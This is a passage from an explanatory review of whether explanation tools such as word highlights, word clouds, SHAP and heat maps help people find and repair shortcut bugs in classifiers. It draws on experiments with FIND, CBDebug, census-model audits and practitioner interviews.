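Deleting words can also make a classifier worse. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) reports that a 2019 study of sentiment analysis by Tongshuang Wu, Daniel Weld and Jeffrey Heer found that improvements to individual predictions can together worsen overall performance.

This can happen because people who are debugging look mostly at mistakes. Suppose a film-review classifier treats "long" as a sign of a negative review. It labels 100 validation reviews containing the word as negative, and 88 of them are. The other 12 are positive reviews with phrases such as "the best film in a long time". Someone who opens only those 12 sees "long" highlighted in every one and bans it, which corrects them all. But 20 of the 88 negative reviews, which the person didn't read, contained no other strong evidence, so the classifier now gets them wrong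 and makes eight fewer correct predictions overall.

Bans that are harmless individually can also do harm in combination. If 50 negative reviews contain both "dull" and "slow", and either word is enough for the right prediction, then banning one word changes nothing, and two people who each tested one of the bans would both approve it. With both words banned, the classifier would get all 50 reviews wrong unless it found other evidence in them.

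A developer could prevent both losses by undoing every ban that lowers the validation score. But this would also restore the newsgroup header words, because banning them lowers that score too.

This may be why cleaning the newsgroup classifier went so well. It relied on so many shortcuts that workers who deleted everything unrelated to religion were mostly deleting shortcuts. Reviews have fewer shortcuts, and much of their useful evidence is in ordinary words like "problems".

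### Disabling parts of a neural network

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues designed FIND to show people what the whole model has learned, which avoids the pitfalls of explaining single predictions. They tested it on convolutional neural networks, which classify a text by looking for short phrases. Each network had 30 features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. For every feature, FIND draws a word cloud of the phrases that activate it most. Ten crowd workers then say which category the word cloud fits, if any. If the majority's answer differs from the category the feature supports, FIND disables the feature.

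The network's last step turns the features into a probability for each category:

p = softmax( (W ⊙ Q) f + b )

f holds the values of the 30 features, W holds the weight of each feature for each category, and b holds a constant for each category. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. To disable a feature, FIND replaces its column in Q with zeros. It then retrains the weights in this last step and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The network therefore cannot learn a new shortcut, but it can rely more on shortcuts among the remaining features.

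In the first of the three experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether workers could judge a network's features from word clouds. The workers could tell which features mattered, but disabling the ones they rated worst hardly helped. In networks trained on 500 restaurant reviews, disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the F-score from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated ones raised it to 0.743. In networks that sorted product reviews into four types of product, disabling the best-rated features lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.744, and disabling the worst-rated ones lowered it to 0.821.

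The same procedure failed on another kind of network, which reads text word by word in both directions. Disabling its ten best-rated features changed the score on restaurant reviews by only 0.001. The researchers suspect that the word clouds did not accurately show what those features did.

In another experiment, the researchers used test sets that differed from the training data. They trained one classifier to distinguish atheism messages from Christianity messages, with headers and footers removed, and tested it on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. They trained another to classify sentiment in clothing reviews and tested it on reviews of other products. The scores are F-scores averaged over the two categories.

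| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | Newsgroup messages | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup messages | Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

In the newsgroup classifier, the workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Many of the prominent phrases for atheism were names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. In the clothing classifier, the votes disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews because parents report that a child loves something. The gain on music reviews was tiny by comparison, since most of the clothing classifier's features were already relevant.

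The remaining experiment was about gender bias, and in one case the crowd made the bias worse. One classifier labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and the other labeled texts as abusive or not. The bias measure is the sum of two absolute differences from the overall error rate, one for texts that mention women and one for texts that mention men. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of all harmless texts, but 20% of those that mention women and 1% of those that mention men, its false-positive gap is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19.

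| Classifier | Who chose the features | F-score | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody (original) | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Crowd | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not | Nobody (original) | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive or not | Crowd | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
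| Abusive or not | One annotator | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The researchers told workers not to treat gender words as evidence. But many features of the abuse classifier detected phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", so the workers reasonably judged those features relevant to abuse and kept them. With 12 other features disabled, the network probably relied more on the gendered ones, though the researchers did not test this. They then had one annotator disable every feature that involved gender words, whatever else it detected. This reduced the bias but lowered the F-score by 4 points. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later cited this classifier as a success for FIND, they must have meant the annotator's version.

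None of these experiments had a group that worked without word clouds. Such a group would be hard to create because internal features, unlike words on a blacklist, are just numbers to people until somebody describes them. Disabling the same number of features at random would be a more practical control. The results also provide little evidence about how individuals differ, because ten people's votes were combined into a single edit for each network, and there were only three networks per task.

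### The same feedback with different updates

How the model is updated after feedback can matter as much as the feedback itself. The best demonstration is an image study, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025). Six people worked on classifiers that first score an image for a set of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predict the category from those scores alone. The explanation is the list of concepts, so it is global. Participants marked the concepts that were irrelevant to the task.

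One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually reveals the answer. Another used MetaShift, a dataset with a similar flaw. The researchers tried several ways of updating the models using each participant's choices. The table gives accuracy on the group of images where the model did worst, such as waterbirds on land. PIP-Net shows its concepts as patches cut from training images, and the post-hoc model shows them as words.

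| Update | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, birds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove the concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove them and retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Remove them and retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the concepts hurt the post-hoc model's performance, perhaps because it had only 10 to 30 concepts and had put little weight on the useful ones. After ordinary retraining, models often relied on the same shortcut through different features. On the bird pictures, the post-hoc model lost concepts such as "beach" and "forest" and learned "water" and "bamboo" instead, much as a text classifier replaces "Posting" with "Host".

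CBDebug, the researchers' own method, changes how much each training image counts. It scores every image for the concepts that the person removed. It then makes a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, so that backgrounds no longer predict the category, and trains a small model to estimate the probability η that an image's scores and label came from the shuffled copy. The image's weight in retraining is

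u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.3 and the weight 0.43. A waterbird in a forest is much more typical of the shuffled data, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4, and the classifier has to learn to recognize the bird itself. CBDebug also pastes or blends the unwanted backgrounds into some of the low-weight pictures.

Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, and results varied widely among the six participants, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the 51.9% result. Still, the same choices led to worst-group accuracies from 13.9% to 51.9% on the post-hoc bird model, depending only on how the model was updated. A study of SHAP could therefore find no benefit because its retraining method failed to make use of good edits. A bad method would hurt the results of every group of participants, but it would hurt those of the best editors most.

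When Enouen and Galhotra asked a language model to mark the irrelevant concepts, the post-hoc model reached 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on MetaShift after CBDebug, about the same as with people. Choosing the concepts was apparently the easy part, since anyone can see that a beach is not part of a bird. It is harder to decide whether words like "god" or "problems" should count as evidence.

### How giving feedback changes people's view of a model

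People also form an opinion of a classifier while debugging it, and this can affect whether they release it. In the experiment on the 76.5% classifier, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use it. Of the participants who saw explanations, 81% gave reasons that amounted to saying the classifier wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who didn't see them. Being able to give feedback, by contrast, raised trust.

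Smith-Renner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 new participants and a classifier that scored 94.4%. Of those who saw explanations, 80% considered the classifier good enough, compared with 65% of those who did not. Explanations made people judge the weak classifier more harshly and the strong one more favorably, which is what a developer deciding on a release would want. But for the weak classifier at least, explanations had not led to better edits.

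People were much worse at judging whether the classifier had improved. In the first experiment, the classifier stayed the same throughout the session. Participants guessed what it would now predict for an email it had earlier got wrong. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the right answer. They had a reason to, since the researchers had told them that their feedback would update the classifier. But 53% of those who had given no feedback also expected the right answer, and some of them wrote that such programs learn from their own mistakes.

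*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, from July 2026, includes two more tests of this kind. Participants reviewed three rounds of textbook excerpts with the classifier's top five words highlighted. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the category and rated the words, and a third did both and also replaced the words with better ones. The two groups that gave feedback waited 45 seconds between rounds for an update that never happened. The classifier's accuracy was 80% in every round.

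In two experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 computing students, giving feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy. But in both experiments, participants thought the classifier was more accurate in the third round than in the first, including the group that gave no feedback. A developer who feels that her classifier is improving with each round of edits may therefore just be getting used to it.

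According to the abstract, feedback did lower trust and perceived accuracy in a third experiment, in which 107 people corrected a face detector. But neither effect was statistically significant in the paper's own tests, although perceived accuracy was borderline. The significant result was that people who redrew the detector's boxes thought it had changed for the worse, compared with people who only marked its answers right or wrong.

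The textbook experiments were almost a debugging study. The researchers introduced a bug by reversing the classifier's weights for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence of a history book. Participants who edited the highlighted words could have removed them. But the researchers never applied the edits, so the experiments don't establish whether people would have repaired the classifier.

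### No direct test of SHAP and Anchors

Preliminary searches found no study in which practitioners used SHAP and Anchors to choose blacklists and data edits that were then scored by retraining the model. The searches were not exhaustive, and a company may have run such a test without publishing it. The closest substitute is the hockey and baseball experiment, which used crowd workers, a simpler kind of highlight and a classifier trained on too little data.

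| Study | What people saw | What they edited | Comparison | Does it isolate the effect of explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | Important words and category shares | Words, weights and labels | A system without explanations or word feedback | No, the editing tools differed too |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME | Words to delete | Two ways of choosing messages | No, everyone saw explanations |
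| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Three highlighted words | Words or labels | The same feedback without highlights | Yes, and they made almost no difference |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Word clouds | Internal features | The original network | No, everyone saw word clouds |
| Enouen and Galhotra (images) | Lists of concepts | Concepts to remove | Several ways of updating the model | No, everyone saw the concepts |
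| *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (text experiments) | Five highlighted words | Words and labels | No feedback | No, everyone saw highlights and nobody retrained the model |

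## Do working practitioners find bugs with these tools?

Most of the experiments in which people edited words or data used crowd workers, who rarely build classifiers. Several research teams have watched or interviewed practitioners. Their results seem to conflict because studies often treat three separate steps of debugging as one.

### Noticing, identifying and repairing

Noticing means realizing that something is wrong with a model, identifying means finding the cause, and repairing means making a change that improves the retrained model. With the newsgroup classifier, a developer first has to doubt a model that scores 94.0% on held-out messages. She then has to discover that it relies on "Posting" and other header words, and remove those words without causing the retrained model to rely on the posters' names instead.

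Developers can fail at any of these steps. Suppose 60% of them notice the problem, half of those find its cause, and half of those repair it. Only 15% end up with a better classifier, but the success rate would be 60% in a study that measured whether developers noticed the problem.

Explanations should also be most valuable when a classifier's predictions look fine. If the classifier makes obvious mistakes, the developer can notice them by reading its predictions. But a shortcut may cause no visible mistakes in ordinary testing, so she needs a shifted test set, an explanation or a lucky guess to notice it.

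### How data scientists read SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a flawed model. The model used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had first asked six other data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into the exercise.

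Five participants used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect the model directly. Everyone received a tutorial, explored the data and the model, and answered ten questions, six of them about the problems.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
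| The training data were from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Many high earners had a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 |
| One type of employer had three different names | 1 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. The scoring was generous, since participants succeeded if they expressed confusion or suspicion or asked for more tests. The questions also hinted at where to look, for instance by asking how age related to income. The two problems that most people noticed hardly required an explanation tool, because anyone can doubt whether a model from 1994 still works. Participants noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 attempts.

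The false ages show how a correct explanation can mislead. Data scientists often fill in missing values with the average, and the researchers imitated this by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. The model learned to associate age 38 with high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same corrupted data as the model, so the agreement showed that SHAP had described the model correctly, but not that the model was right about people aged 38.

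Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. These participants could not explore the data themselves. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features seemed the most important.

People who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated it about as ready for release as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a high rating for release.

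Only 5.6% of them could accurately say what the score on a local explanation meant, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the correct labels. Someone who mistook the scores for predictions would read the SHAP value of 0.30 for "not" in the "not bad" review as a 30% probability that the review is positive. SHAP users answered questions about their charts less accurately than GAM users did and found the work more demanding.

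For text, SHAP usually appears as highlighted words, which are simpler than these charts, although people misjudge highlights too. The more serious limitation is that every participant had an explanation tool, so Kaur and colleagues show that practitioners can misuse SHAP, but not whether they would have noticed fewer problems without it.

### When the predictions look right

The other experiments on whether people notice bugs used images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps of the areas that had influenced each prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason.

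One of the models was sound and the others had different bugs. The heat maps came from three gradient-based methods, not from SHAP. The sound model received median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the method. A model trained on wrong labels received medians of 1 or 2, and participants overwhelmingly said this was because its predictions were wrong. Predictions were also the reason they rejected a model whose last layer had randomly reset weights and one that had to classify unfamiliar breeds.

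The exception was a model that relied on a shortcut in the background of the pictures. Most participants noticed the sign of this bug, saying that the heat map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, with medians of 2 or 3, and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that people relied mainly on predictions, which is true for most of the bugs. For shortcuts, the results suggest that people use explanations but hesitate to reject a model because of them.

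They tested more methods without human participants, including Kernel SHAP and LIME, and all of these gave weight to the misleading background. But when they trained a model with 10% of the labels wrong, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the one from a model trained with the correct label. If this holds for text, SHAP may help a developer find words to ban but not find mislabelled messages.

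*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) later tested whether an almost ideal explanation would help. The researchers gave people with machine-learning experience two models meant to detect trains and buses. They had trained one on correctly labelled examples and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks that they had deliberately labelled as trains and buses.

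Participants studied 32 examples with both models' predictions. They then answered 15 questions, most of which asked which model was more likely to classify a new picture correctly. Some saw heat maps from one of two popular methods, SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Others saw "oracle" heat maps, which the researchers had drawn by simple rules to make the answer almost obvious. Without explanations, people answered 67.8% of the questions correctly.

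| Heat map | Shown with the examples only | Shown with the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8%. The drop to 48.9% came closest, narrowly missing significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even the oracle produced no significant gain on this task or on a second one, in which people predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

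But this is weak evidence that ideal explanations don't help. The percentages and their margins of error are consistent with groups of only six or seven people. With margins of about 10 points, the oracle's 7.8-point gain could be real or due to chance. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

The participants' descriptions of the models are more informative. On the first task, 41.7% of those who saw oracle heat maps mentioned that one model mistook other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. These percentages also come from very few people. If the difference is real, the oracle heat maps helped people identify the fault but did little to help them decide which model to trust with a particular picture.

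### Finding the cause

The most encouraging study of practitioners also used images. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners an hour each with a classifier for ten bird species. They had to decide whether a company could release the classifier and, if not, what to improve.

The researchers had planted bugs by choosing which pictures to train the classifier on. For example, every picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no picture of another species did. All the pine grosbeaks were red males, so the classifier did not recognize the yellow females.

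Participants could compare pictures, heat maps and lists of the features the model used for each species. They could also search for a feature such as "cactus" and read a page of facts about the birds. They earned one point for identifying a bug and suggesting a suitable repair, and half a point for identifying it without a suitable repair.

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. The average score was 3.5, and some experienced participants identified as many as seven bugs. Many of the proposed repairs were specific, such as treating male and female grosbeaks as separate categories. But nobody carried out the repairs, so the study doesn't show whether they would have worked.

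Participants found it harder to notice bugs when the predictions were correct. They concentrated on species the classifier often confused, and most did not consider that it could be right for the wrong reason until the researchers prompted them. Some found shortcuts behind correct predictions by accident while investigating mistakes. Nobody would prompt practitioners in ordinary work, so the success rate probably overstates how often they would discover a shortcut on their own.

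People also identified wrong causes. Some assumed that a feature highlighted in a correct prediction must be a good one. Others formed a theory from a few heat maps and did not test it on more pictures. One participant decided early that the classifier relied too much on color, looked for confirmation, and missed which colors and species were involved.

Balayn and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, and they offered participants many kinds at once. Participants often used a local explanation to form a theory and a global one to check it, or the other way around. The study therefore supports the set of tools as a whole, including some that SHAP and Anchors do not provide in their basic form.

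Images also differ from text in ways that could make bugs easier or harder to find. A person can scan dozens of pictures and notice that the background is always highlighted, but has to read messages one by one. However, if a heat map marks a bird's wing, it doesn't show whether the model is using the wing's color, shape or texture, whereas if SHAP highlights "Posting", the developer at least knows which word to investigate.

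### Understanding without a repair

Nelen's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, came closer to addressing repair. Nelen worked with the scientific publisher Elsevier to design a tool for data scientists who build language-processing systems on large language models. He first studied what they needed, then built the tool to fit their existing workflow.

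Nelen used practical interviews and a dataset about fairness to evaluate a tool that showed how uncertain a model was, scored the words and word fragments that influenced its output, and explained why it produced one output instead of another. The tool fitted the data scientists' workflow and helped them understand the model, but it did not give them the insights they needed to improve the model's accuracy or act on their error analysis.

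This is a counterexample to the idea that understanding automatically leads to repair. It is also close to practice, since the tool's design followed its users' needs. But the thesis does not show that explanations fail to improve retrained models, because interviews measure what people think they can do with a tool. A data scientist who prompts a large language model may also have no training data to edit.

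### What practitioners use and complain about

Practitioners use SHAP despite these problems. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 language processing specialists between December 2023 and September 2024, most of them from industry and the rest from universities. Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods. They applied these methods to tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to jobs. The paper does not name Anchors among the methods.

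Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals, but this doesn't mean that the methods failed at debugging. The most common goal was to justify predictions, so that doctors, clients or other users would trust the model. Some interviewees did want to debug or improve models, but the figures don't show whether they were more or less satisfied than the others.

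Several of the complaints would affect debugging too:

- Explanations take a lot of memory and computing time, and the usual methods become impractical for very large language models.
- There are no agreed measures of a good explanation, and it is hard to compare the output of different methods.
- Some software libraries are poorly maintained, which makes the methods difficult to use.
- Explanations are harder to interpret in an unfamiliar field, for instance when a language-processing engineer works on medical texts.
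- Good explanations are harder to get for models trained on languages other than English.

The sample was small and not representative. The researchers contacted 94 experts, but only 14 expressed interest, and one more joined through a referral. Practice may also have changed since the interviews ended. Dhaini and colleagues expected practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they moved to larger language models, but also argued that many tasks don't need such models.

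### Would experts with more time do better?

Supporters of explanation methods can reply that most of these studies tested people in unfavorable conditions. The 11 data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed rated their familiarity with the census data at 2 out of 7 on average. The participants in the bird study knew little about birds and had only an hour. Someone who knows the data well and can explore it for days might recognize a strange feature immediately and have time to test it.

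Some findings support this reply. In the survey of 197 people, those with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to release the model. In the bird study, participants who had experience with image models generally identified more bugs. Participants also used the page of facts about the birds to form and check theories. Participants who got stuck succeeded after the researchers described how others had used the explanations, so training might help as much as extra time.

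Experience did not reliably help practitioners find bugs, though. One survey participant with four years of machine-learning experience saw nothing suspicious in the manipulated charts, while the spike around age 38 worried another who had only two months' experience. In the bird study, three of the seven most experienced practitioners found fewer than two bugs. These three did not want to look for bugs by examining the model's features, and one of them was interested only in a kind of error that the tool did not cover.

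The interviews about everyday work are harder to reconcile with the reply. The practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed described their own projects rather than an hour with unfamiliar data, and most still found their methods insufficient. The evaluation at Elsevier supports the same conclusion. Both studies rely on opinions, which can overstate or understate how useful a method is. SHAP also did not improve the decisions of the three fraud analysts when these were measured. The analysts knew their data well too, but they were not looking for faults in a model.

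A link between experience and success also doesn't show that explanations help experts. Suppose experts find four bugs with explanations and beginners find two. If experts would have found four without explanations and beginners one, the explanations helped only the beginners. Neither Kaur and colleagues nor Balayn and colleagues had a control group, so they can't rule this out.
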